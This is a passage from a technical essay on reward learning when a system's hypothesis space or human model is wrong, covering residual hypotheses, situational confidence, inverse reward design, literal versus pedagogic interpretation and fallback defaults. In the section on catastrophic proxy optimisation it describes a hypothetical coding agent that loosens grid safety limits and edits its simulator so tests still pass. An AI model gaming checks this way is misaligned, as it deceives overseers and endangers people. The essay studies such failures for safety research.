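A builder can choose a flat likelihood, which gives every possible observation the same probability. With two observations, "silent" and "mentions lava", each gets 0.5, so x is 0.5³ = 0.125. But the result depends on how the builder divides up the observations. If she splits "mentions lava" into nine penalty sizes, there are ten observations and each gets 0.1. Three silent proxies then reduce the probability of the residual hypothesis from 10% to 0.03%, instead of to 3.7%. For a continuous quantity, such as a penalty between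 0 and some maximum, making the maximum ten times larger divides the density of every observation by ten.

A noise model is more specific. It treats an unexplained input as random scatter around something the system can predict, such as the behaviour it had already planned. The builder must choose the width of that scatter. Suppose the noise model is a normal curve centred on the plan, and a person's input differs from the plan by one unit. With a standard deviation of 1, the density at the input is 0.24. With a standard deviation of about 7, it falls to 0.056 because the curve is spread too thin. With a standard deviation of about 0.22, it falls to less than 0.0001 because the input is too far out. A width that is much too large or too small can therefore keep the residual hypothesis from ever being favoured.

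A threshold on fit needs no likelihood for "something else". The system calculates how surprising the data are under each named hypothesis, and raises an alarm if they are too improbable even under the best one. Three silent proxies would not trigger an alarm, because they are the most probable outcome if lava is harmless. Nor would two silent proxies and one with a lava penalty, since a designer who doesn't mind lava would write at least one penalty in three drafts 27% of the time. Three silent proxies and three with penalties would trigger an alarm at a 5% cutoff, because under either hypothesis there is only a 1.6% probability that three or more of the six proxies would go against it. The cutoff is again a matter of judgement, and an alarm doesn't give the robot another probability of harm to use.

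The builder can also guess what the missing hypothesis would explain. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for supersymmetry, a proposed extension of particle physics. It starts with four core theories and five "unconceived alternatives", each of which raises the probability of a particular piece of evidence. Combining each core theory with every subset of the five gives 128 theories, all with definite likelihoods. The equivalent for lava would be "some unknown reason makes the designer leave lava out", under which silence about lava is highly probable. This hypothesis could compete with "harmless", as the forgetful designer did under model averaging. But the builder would have to suspect already that silence about lava is the weak point in order to write this hypothesis down.

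### Ten per cent for "something else" in the lava example

With the flat likelihood of 0.5 for each outcome, the lava example comes out as follows.

| Proxies received | P(residual hypothesis) | P(harmful) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 50% | go round |
| silent | 10% | 14% | go round |
| silent, silent | 6.3% | 4.3% | cross |
| silent, silent, silent | 3.7% | 2.0% | cross |
| ten silent | 0.06% | 0.03% | cross |
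| silent, penalising, silent | 23.6% | 19.4% | go round |

The robot starts to cross at the second silent proxy, as it did without a residual hypothesis. Each silence has a probability of 0.9 if lava is harmless and 0.5 under the residual hypothesis, so each additional silent proxy multiplies the odds of "harmless" over the residual hypothesis by 1.8. The system's model of this designer is wrong, but it fits her proxies very well, so the residual hypothesis becomes less probable.

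The residual hypothesis gains probability when the designer's drafts treat lava inconsistently. The sequence silent, penalising, silent has a probability of 0.081 if lava is harmless, 0.009 if it is harmful and 0.125 under the residual hypothesis, whose own probability rises to 23.6%. In the long run, the residual hypothesis becomes more probable than both named hypotheses only if the designer leaves lava out of between 27% and 73% of her drafts. The designer in the example never thinks about lava, so she leaves it out of every draft. Even in the one sequence where the residual hypothesis gains probability, it doesn't change the decision, because the probability of harm under the named hypotheses alone would be 10%, and the robot would still go round the lava.

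A builder could keep every value of x and plan for the worst one instead of choosing between them. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces a theory like this, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the system judges each action by its worst expected result across that set. In the lava example, the worst case is x = 1. The probability of harm is then 11.8% after three silent proxies and 19.5% after ten, so the robot always goes round the lava. But the same rule would keep the robot off any terrain that the designer consistently left out of her proxies, including terrain she left out because it was fine.

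### Situational confidence

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) and the longer *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) give the fullest implementation in reward learning. The robots in both papers learn a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) that is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between a cup and the table. If a person cares about a feature that is missing from the robot's list, an ordinary Bayesian learner still only compares its existing weightings with one another and does not test whether any of them is right.

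Bobu and colleagues use the rationality coefficient β to answer the second question. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the weights and β, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(weights, β | input) ∝ P(input | weights, β) × P(weights, β).

The likelihood is the Boltzmann model, which at β = 0 gives every possible input the same probability, whatever the weights are. The likelihood therefore cancels, and the posterior over the weights is the same as the prior, as if the robot had ignored the input. This makes β = 0 a residual hypothesis with a flat likelihood.

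Suppose the robot compares a demonstration with 1,500 possible routes. At β = 0, each route has a probability of 1 in 1,500. Suppose that at a high β, each weighting spreads 90% of the probability evenly over its 15 best routes and the rest evenly over the others. If the demonstrated route is among the 15 best for some weighting, a high β makes it 90 times as probable under that weighting as β = 0 does. If it isn't among the best for any weighting, a high β makes it only about a tenth as probable, so a low β fits the demonstration better under every weighting.

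Bobu and colleagues therefore interpret β as "situational confidence", a measure of how well the robot's list of rewards can explain what the person is doing. Since only the product of β and the weights affects the predictions, they scale every weight vector to length one so that the values of β are comparable.

### Demonstrations with and without a missing feature

In the 2020 experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The calculation covered 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled routes to approximate the normalising constant.

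When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was on the list, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weighting. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 together, the robot still found the correct weighting, but the most probable β fell from 100 for a single good demonstration to around 1.

The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which depended on a feature that wasn't on the list. As designed, the probability spread over all the weightings and concentrated at the lowest values of β. The robot could not infer what people wanted, and its low confidence reflected this.

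The method failed when people stood somewhere else while the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some routes that avoided the person's body then happened to avoid the laptop too, and from each of these demonstrations the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest route around their bodies, which passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot somewhat favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than when people were really avoiding the laptop.

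As in the lava problem, a listed explanation fits by coincidence, so there is no misfit to detect. The demonstrations that went near the laptop helped because they broke the coincidence, but three proxies that omit lava, from a designer who never thinks about it, all support the same explanation. Joint inference would make the lava case worse, because higher values of β fit the omission better and the robot would report high situational confidence.

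The method can also wrongly indicate that the correct reward is missing from the list. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot measured as the sum of the distances along the route. The best route by that measure drops straight to the table and stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration fit every reward on the list poorly, although all 12 together led to the correct weighting. The correct reward was on the list, and the fit was poor because the robot's formula differed from people's idea of staying close to a table.

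### Corrections during a task

A robot that learns from corrections has less time. A person pushes the arm while it is moving, and the robot has to decide at once what the push means. Full joint inference would be too slow, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed:

β = k ÷ [2λ × (squared effort of the push − squared effort of the smallest push with the same effect on the features)].

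Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. If k is 7, λ is 1 and the squared effort of the push is 10, then β is 3.5 when the smallest equivalent push has a squared effort of 9, and 0.5 when it has a squared effort of 3. A person who wants the cup nearer the table pushes roughly straight down. If she wants it farther from her body instead, she pushes sideways, and the cup may also drop a little. Her push was an inefficient way to lower the cup, so the low β suggests that she wanted something else.

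The robot then uses a variable E, which is 1 if some weighting on its list can explain the push and 0 if none can. The researchers recorded pushes from people who had been told what to correct, and found which values of β were typical for each value of E. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that E is 1 from the β of a new push. If E is 1, the Boltzmann model applies. If E is 0, the robot treats the change in features as random noise around its current plan, so the push carries no information about the weights. E = 0 is therefore a residual hypothesis, with this noise model as its likelihood.

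The robot then updates its weights:

new weights = old weights − α × P(E = 1) × (features of the corrected route − features of the planned route),

where α is the size of a full step and P(E = 1) takes into account both the efficiency of the push and the change it made. If the robot is certain that it can explain the push, this is the standard update. If it is certain that it can't, the weights stay as they were. In between, a push that would normally change a weight by 0.4 changes it by 0.1 if P(E = 1) is 25%.

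Bobu and colleagues show that if the noise model is extremely wide or extremely narrow, the probability of E = 0 goes to zero and the robot learns from every push. They used the recorded pushes to help set the width and had no automatic way to set it.

The recordings came from 12 people who each corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or its angle. The researchers then analysed the recordings as if the robot knew only some of these features. The estimated β was significantly higher for pushes that the robot's features could explain. The unexplained pushes still changed the features the robot knew, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions.

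Another 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, then took part in a live study. In two tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature on its list in one task but not in the other. Each participant saw the desired route beforehand and worked with both a standard robot, which treated each push as fully reliable, and one that estimated β.

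When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), meaning the robot's behaviour stayed closer to what the researchers had specified. The robot also changed its weights less along the way, and people reported undoing fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly in regret (p = 0.9991). This is good evidence that estimating β does not greatly increase regret in that case, but a study of 12 people could miss a small increase. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same live study, so it counts only once.

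### What a low β can and cannot identify

Bobu and colleagues state that their approach cannot tell a missing reward from a wrong human model. Both errors make the person's behaviour improbable under every weighting on the list and lower β. They need different repairs, though. If people avoid their own bodies and the robot has no feature for this, it needs one. But if people lower a cup gradually because that is how they understand "close to the table", adding a feature for some other goal would make the robot worse.

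Bobu and colleagues consider it a more fundamental limitation that a larger list of rewards makes a missing reward harder to notice, because another reward on the list will probably fit any single input. The robot then wrongly attributes the misfit to a little noise. They expect more varied data to help, since a wrong reward that explains one demonstration is less likely to explain many different ones. Their experiments used only a few features and simple movements, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a large neural network as the reward model.

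### When the residual hypothesis wins

Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot working alongside a person should stop and ask for clarification if, for every weighting, the most probable β is below some threshold. A robot that receives occasional corrections could instead discard the ones it can't explain and carry on. Discarding is easy to automate, but it doesn't solve the original problem. In the live study, a robot with no feature for the cup's angle avoided learning something false about the table, but it did not learn to hold the cup upright. A third option, reverting to the literal proxy, makes sense only if the proxy is safer than the inference.

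A robot can ask more useful questions if it can identify what it is unsure about. Merker and colleagues sort the features on the robot's list into three groups: features the demonstrations covered well, features people neglected, and features that don't matter for the task. They identify neglected features by how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, and use a language model to identify irrelevant ones. The robot assumes the irrelevant features have weights near zero and asks about the neglected ones. In simulations with few questions, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8%.

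This 2026 method still needs someone to supply a list of candidate features. It can detect that a person ignored the distance between the cup and her body only if that distance is on the list. It could not detect this in the experiment where Bobu and colleagues left the distance out.

To go beyond the list, a system has to come up with new hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, built a program that does this for a game in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. The blocks in a round can spell between 145 and 807 words. At each step, the program proposes only a few words that would complete the letters stacked so far, and drops those that make the latest move irrational. If the stack reads "ink", it may propose "pink", but it drops that word when the player covers the "p" block with a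 "t". The program was about as accurate as one that considered every word, and its guesses were more like those of the 100 people who played the game.

The program proposes new goals at every step, even when the old ones fit well. That could matter in the lava example, where the existing hypotheses fit so well that a system that waited for a poor fit would never look for new ones. But the program has information about which words exist and which letters tend to go together. A reward learner would need a comparable source of ideas about what designers want and overlook.

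Suppose such a system, or its builder, later thinks of a designer who never considers lava and is always silent. As in Earman's account, the new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all. If it gets half of the catch-all's 10%, the probability of harm after three silent proxies is 7.4%, and the robot still crosses. If it gets the full 10%, the probability is 11.8%, and the robot goes around. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid Earman's worry about shrinking shares by never giving the catch-all a number, but a robot that has to act can't do that. The probability it reserves at the start therefore limits how much a new hypothesis can change the robot's decision later.

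## Falling back on the literal reading of the proxy reward

A system that can't rely on its reward inference can instead take the designer's proxy reward literally. Researchers use "literal" in two senses. A literal optimiser maximises the proxy as written, without inferring anything. A literal interpreter still infers a reward from the person's behaviour, but assumes she was only pursuing her goal and not trying to teach the system.

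An interpreter that assumes the designer is teaching infers more from what she leaves out. Suppose it assumes that a designer who minds lava will almost always mention it so that the robot can learn. It might then give a proxy that omits lava a probability of 0.99 if lava is harmless and 0.01 if it is harmful. The original model in the lava example uses 0.9 and 0.1. It describes a designer who only reacts to what she sees in her tests, so it is a literal interpreter, although it is wrong about the test maps.

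| System | After 1 silent proxy | After 3 silent proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Literal optimiser | cross | cross |
| Interpreter that expects teaching | 1% harmful, cross | about 1 in a million, cross |
| Literal interpreter, wrong test maps | 10% harmful, go round | 0.14% harmful, cross |
| Literal interpreter, correct test maps | 50% harmful, go round | 50% harmful, go round |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people hear "some of the apples are red" as "not all of them are", which linguists call pragmatic rather than literal interpretation. The comparison fits because the system considers why a designer would give this proxy to a robot that optimises it. But the designer in their model wants good behaviour in training and isn't trying to teach the system, so the system is a literal interpreter in the sense used here.

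### The case for the literal optimiser

The designer can predict what a literal optimiser will do on a given map, and if it does something strange, she can look for the reward term that caused it. An inferring system's decisions also depend on a prior, a likelihood and a set of assumed test maps, and she may have chosen none of them. The literal optimiser doesn't use a human model, so errors in one can't affect its behaviour.

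Inverse reward design mainly assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in training. This assumption also supports taking the proxy literally in training, since an agent that optimises it will usually do well there, as Alice's program did on every list of flights she tested. If the assumption is false, the literal reading loses this support, but the inference also rests on a false assumption.

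In a few tasks the designer can write down exactly what she wants, so reward inference is unnecessary. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every other position is enough.

### Where the designer did not look

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good behaviour in places the designer never tested. In the lava example, the proxy has no term for lava, so the literal optimiser assigns the shortcut a value of +2 and crosses after the first draft. If half of such designers would mind the crossing, its true average value is −9.

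Language models show a similar pattern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Later the model reaches outputs whose quality the proxy measures poorly, and superficial features dominate the score. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) extends the comparison to prompts, which leave out requirements the user took for granted, so an agent can satisfy the wording while violating the intent.

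Even a small error in the proxy can lead to the worst possible result. Van Roy describes a machine with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large reward. Suppose the goal is worth 20, and that after each visit the machine spends about 100 steps in the common state before it can reach the stepping stone again. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. The designer gives the stepping stone +1 instead of −1 because it leads somewhere good. Under this proxy, staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, while repeating the full round earns only 0.21. The literal optimiser therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

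Rewards learned from people can contain the same error. In an early experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, researchers trained a program on people's comparisons of short clips. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program stopped at the top. According to Van Roy, people preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the learning method treated that progress as the goal.

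### The Lavaland experiments

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal optimiser with an inferring agent on grid maps called Lavaland. The robot was supposed to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

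In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Different weights on the two sensors explained the designer's proxy equally well, so the inferring agent headed for a target that both sensors detected. In both versions, the inferring agent entered lava less often than the literal optimiser.

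The researchers then removed the lava indicator. In each cell, the robot observed 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to assign rewards of 1 to targets, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. When the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict these rewards from the raw numbers, the results were similar to those of the simpler versions.

Both agents did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used only the labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell on a map as a target. Inference was also harder, because the agents had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned from the labels, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

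In the Lavaland comparison, the inferring agent differed from the literal optimiser in both having a posterior over rewards and planning for the worst reward in a sample from it. An agent that maximised expected reward would have acted on the average of its candidate rewards and ignored its uncertainty. The inferring agent also knew what the training map contained, which the system in the lava example gets wrong. Lavaland is therefore good evidence that a cautious agent with a correct designer model beats a literal optimiser, but a builder choosing a fallback needs to know how the optimiser compares with an agent whose model is wrong.

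*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also avoids relying on a single proxy by training a system against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

### When optimising a fixed proxy becomes catastrophic

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable literal optimiser does worse than a system that knows nothing. It defines catastrophe using two baselines. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably disastrous. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two.

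The main theorem sets a minimum on how much information a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits of information about the true reward ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the flips of two biased coins. One coin's chance of heads is the threshold. The other's is the expected true reward from optimising the best uninformed reward function, plus half the standard deviation of that true reward.

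If the coins have chances of 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, if p is one in a million, and half a terabyte if p is one in a trillion. According to the paper, real requirements are likely to be far larger. In its example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most are unattainable.

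The theorem assumes that reward depends only on outcomes, that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. It also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to what the designer wants, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because somebody who dislikes one blackout will dislike others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, with p measuring how attainable a whole group is. The paper argues that p can still be tiny. But if a capable agent can almost always reach some group, the minimum falls to a few bits and the theorem no longer implies that a safe proxy is hard to write.

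The main example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy reward that counts outages and passed tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. A designer can't forbid every such trick in advance, because she can only forbid the ones she has thought of.

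A weaker optimiser is safer under these conditions. The paper proves that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy beats the uninformed baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. This result, called Goldilocks' law, doesn't guarantee that a particular designer's proxy will do so. A literal fallback that is safe with today's system may therefore stop being safe with a more capable one.

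### Reading people literally

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) makes a separate case for the literal interpreter by comparing it with a pedagogic interpreter, which assumes that the person is teaching. A teacher chooses behaviour that is informative to a literal interpreter, rather than simply pursuing her goal as a doer would.

In their example, a robot watches somebody walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a doer takes the grass or the pavement equally often, but a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the person takes the pavement and the prior odds are even. The literal interpreter, which assumes a doer, assigns a one in three chance that grass is allowed. The pedagogic interpreter, which assumes a teacher, assigns no chance, which is unjustified if the person is a doer.

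Milli and Dragan prove that this mismatch is never the better one. Write U(person, robot) for the payoff that the two share. The literal interpreter is the best response to a doer, and the pedagogic interpreter is the best response to a teacher. The teacher only has to do at least as well as a doer would when paired with a literal interpreter. The proof has three steps:

1. The pedagogic interpreter is the best response to a teacher, so U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal).
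2. With a literal interpreter, a teacher does at least as well as a doer, so U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal).
3. The literal interpreter is the best response to a doer, so U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic).

Together, these give U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, pedagogic), so on any task, mistaking a teacher for a doer is no worse than mistaking a doer for a teacher.

A builder who is confident that people teach should still prefer the pedagogic interpreter. Suppose the four payoffs, in ranked order, are 10, 9, 7 and 3. Compared with the literal interpreter, the pedagogic one gains 1 with a teacher and loses 4 with a doer, so it is better on average only if more than 80% of people are teachers. The proof also assumes that each robot responds perfectly to its type of person, which requires an accurate model of that type.

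### How people actually taught

To study real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group learned that someone else would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also be paid for that person's points. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

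The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic interpreter did significantly worse with doers than the literal interpreter did with teachers. But the literal interpreter also guessed slightly better than the pedagogic one with teachers. That difference was not significant, so it is safest to conclude only that the pedagogic interpreter had no visible advantage even with the people it was designed for. It did have an advantage in simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly.

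Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had behaved like doers, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doers, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When they simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70.0% of the time, the pedagogic interpreter's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal interpreter's hardly changed.

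They also tried a mixture in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one move to the next. An even mixture fitted the teaching group best overall, and the pedagogic interpreter was 97% accurate with people simulated this way. Its accuracy again fell to 90% when each person had a separate mixture.

This explains only part of the result. A pedagogic interpreter with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal interpreter, but the pedagogic interpreter didn't win with real people. People must therefore also differ from the pedagogic model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic interpreter more, and Milli and Dragan don't know what those differences are.

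Giving the pedagogic interpreter the mixture model, which predicts people better, did not improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring rewards. Three people have reward A and six have reward B, but the prior treats the two rewards as equally likely. One person with A and two with B give an ambiguous demonstration, so the correct probability that it came from B is two thirds. The first model gets the frequency of every demonstration right, but combined with the even prior it puts this probability at one half. The second model overestimates how often people with B are ambiguous, so it predicts behaviour worse, but it gives the correct answer of two thirds because its error happens to cancel the error in the prior.

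Research on language gives a more mixed picture. In the simulations of *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), literal learners struggled with speakers who relied on context, while learners that modelled the speaker did significantly better. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested the opposite mismatch by giving three language models building instructions from a speaker who meant only what she said. The models kept favouring readings that the context made plausible, even though these were often wrong, and began to add some random-looking actions. Milli and Dragan's theorem ranks this pairing, a literal speaker with a listener who infers from context, last.

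### Other defaults

A fallback does not have to use the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose a default because their cautious planner picks the action with the best worst case, which depends on the reference point that counts as zero. In the lava example, if going round is zero under both candidate rewards, crossing is worth +2 or −20, so the planner goes round. If crossing is zero, going round is worth −2 or +20, and the planner crosses because the worst case for going round is now −2.

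The paper tests three reference points. If the starting state is assigned zero reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the average behaviour in training is assigned zero reward, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The third option uses each candidate reward to compare a route with all the other available routes. Repeating the training behaviour worked best in a preliminary test. The paper suggests that this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map that a familiar route usually existed, and that the best choice will vary with the situation.

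Each default is safe only in some situations. Standing still is fine at the edge of lava but not in motorway traffic. Repeating the training behaviour keeps the robot on dirt and grass, which takes it round the lava, but gives no guidance where every route is new. Keeping the previous objective, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does when it can't explain a push, is only as good as that objective. A robot that returns to its 50% prior goes round the lava, but it crosses if it returns to what it concluded from three proxy rewards that leave out lava.

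Developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, which limits how far it can exploit the proxy. In the version that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* analyses, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to

(base probability) × exp(λ × proxy reward),

where λ sets how hard it optimises. Suppose the base policy crosses lava 10% of the time, and the proxy values crossing at 2. The agent crosses 23% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 86% of the time at λ = 2. At λ = 0 it ignores the proxy, and at very large λ it becomes a literal optimiser.

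A robot can also fall back on obeying orders. An order has one advantage over an old proxy, because the person gives it in the current situation and may be able to see the lava. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who orders one action at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's model is right, inferring what she wants does at least as well on average as obeying her. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, adding extra features to the robot's model did no lasting harm, but a robot whose model lacked relevant features could do worse than an obedient one.

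Asking is the only default that brings in new information about lava. In Van Roy's version of the King Midas story, the genie asks, "are you really sure? even food?" But a robot that is already sure about lava expects to gain little by asking. After three silent proxies, it values a truthful answer at only 0.03. If half of such designers mind lava, the answer is actually worth 10, because always crossing scores −9 on average and crossing only when it is harmless scores +1. A builder who wants the robot to ask about lava therefore can't let the robot decide based on its own estimate of the answer's value.

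### When to switch

A fallback needs a trigger, such as a low situational confidence or a high probability for the residual hypothesis. Milli and colleagues built one for their obedient robot. A robot that infers a reward from a single order by maximum likelihood will follow that order whenever some reward on its list makes the order the best action. If it would often refuse, its list is probably missing something. The robot therefore obeys a fixed number of orders at first and checks whether it would have followed each one by inferring a reward from that order alone. If the share it would have followed falls below a threshold, it stays obedient. Otherwise, it starts to act on its inferences. In simulations with ten initial orders, this did better than pure inference when features were missing and equally well when none were.

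A threshold makes the robot's behaviour change abruptly. With ten orders and a threshold of 85%, the robot acts on its own inferences from then on if there are nine agreements, but always obeys if there are eight, so a single odd order can decide the outcome. Milli and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which the robot obeys with a probability that shrinks towards zero. This is smoother on average, but the person can't tell whether the robot will follow her next order.

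The weighted update that Bobu and colleagues use avoids the jump when the robot is learning a continuous quantity. Suppose a push would normally change a weight by 0.4. If the robot discards every push it is less than 50% sure it can explain, a push at 49% changes nothing and one at 51% changes the weight by the full 0.4. With the weighted update, the changes are 0.196 and 0.204. But a choice between two actions still has to switch at some point, however smoothly the underlying estimates change.

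The default also has to be safer than the inference it replaces. Suppose the system that reserves 10% for "none of the above" receives three proxies, of which only the second penalizes lava. The residual hypothesis rises to 23.6%, and the inference sends the robot round the lava. If the trigger is set at 25%, nothing changes. If it is set at 20%, the robot falls back on the designer's latest proxy, which doesn't mention lava, and crosses. The robot also crosses if the two are blended, because weighting the proxy's +2 by 23.6% and the named hypotheses' −0.2 by 76.4% gives +0.32.

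With three silent proxies, the residual hypothesis is at 3.7% and neither trigger fires. A more sensitive trigger wouldn't help if the default is the literal proxy, because both the proxy and the faulty inference send the robot across the lava.

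## Whether the data can reveal a wrong likelihood

SafeBayes, cross-validation, model averaging and residual hypotheses all respond to how well a model predicts the person's behaviour. But the builder wants the right reward, which the system never observes. In the lava example, the tester model predicts silent proxies well but is wrong about lava. Researchers disagree about how typical this is. Some argue that behaviour alone can never determine what a person wants, while others find that errors in the inferred reward usually shrink as the human model improves.

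### Good predictions with the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans gave reasons to doubt that the data can reveal a wrong likelihood in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from somebody's actions. The algorithm adjusts its model until it predicts those actions, but there is no similar check on the reward it infers.

In one of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A system that models her goal correctly but gets her schedule wrong on two days is right only 98% of the time, so comparing predictive accuracy favours the system that is wrong about her values. The error would show if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first system would predict that she ignores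 it.

A model that captures the real mechanism can still predict finer details less accurately than one that doesn't. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, but models that used only the preceding words predicted the next word better than models that used the trees.

Some errors in the human model show up in behaviour, but late. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days, a standard model with random noise assigned very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on day nine, the whole sequence was best explained under that model as noise, and the estimate returned almost to where it had started. A model that allowed for procrastination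 never assigned high probability to her not caring. The unexpected completion on day nine would have alerted the builder to a problem, but a system that acted on day seven might already have cancelled the task.

Their hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. His behaviour across many imagined situations is what we would expect if he values smoking, but also if he is addicted and doesn't value it. More observations of Bob smoking can't show which theory is right. People who favour the second theory rely on what they know about addiction.

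### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan's example of nine people, in which the human model that predicts better is worse at inferring rewards, also shows how model averaging can favour the wrong model. The table shows how many people gave each of three demonstrations, here called X, Y and Z, and the probability that each of the two human models assigns to it.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
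| People with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Reward B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reward B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine demonstrations, given each person's reward. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. The second scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, a quarter as much.

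To score the inferences, start from even odds between A and B, apply Bayes' rule to each demonstration, and multiply the probabilities that the model ends up giving to the nine true rewards. X can only come from A and Z only from B, so both models get those six people right with certainty. For each of the three people who gave Y, the first model assigns one half to the true reward, which makes 1/8, or 0.125. The second assigns one third to the person with A and two thirds to each person with B, which makes 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 2.)

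A deployed system wouldn't have access to the nine rewards, so it would have to score each model by the probability of the demonstrations averaged over A and B, as model averaging does. The first model's score is again higher, by a factor of 4.7. With equal priors, model averaging puts 83% of the weight on the first model, even though it infers worse than the second.

The reversal disappears if the prior matches the group. If the system starts at one third for A and two thirds for B, the first model's inference score rises to 0.148 and the second's falls to 0.128. With a correct prior, a model that matches how people behave under every reward gives the best inferences on average. In practice, a builder who corrects one part of a system while another is still wrong can make the result worse.

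### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

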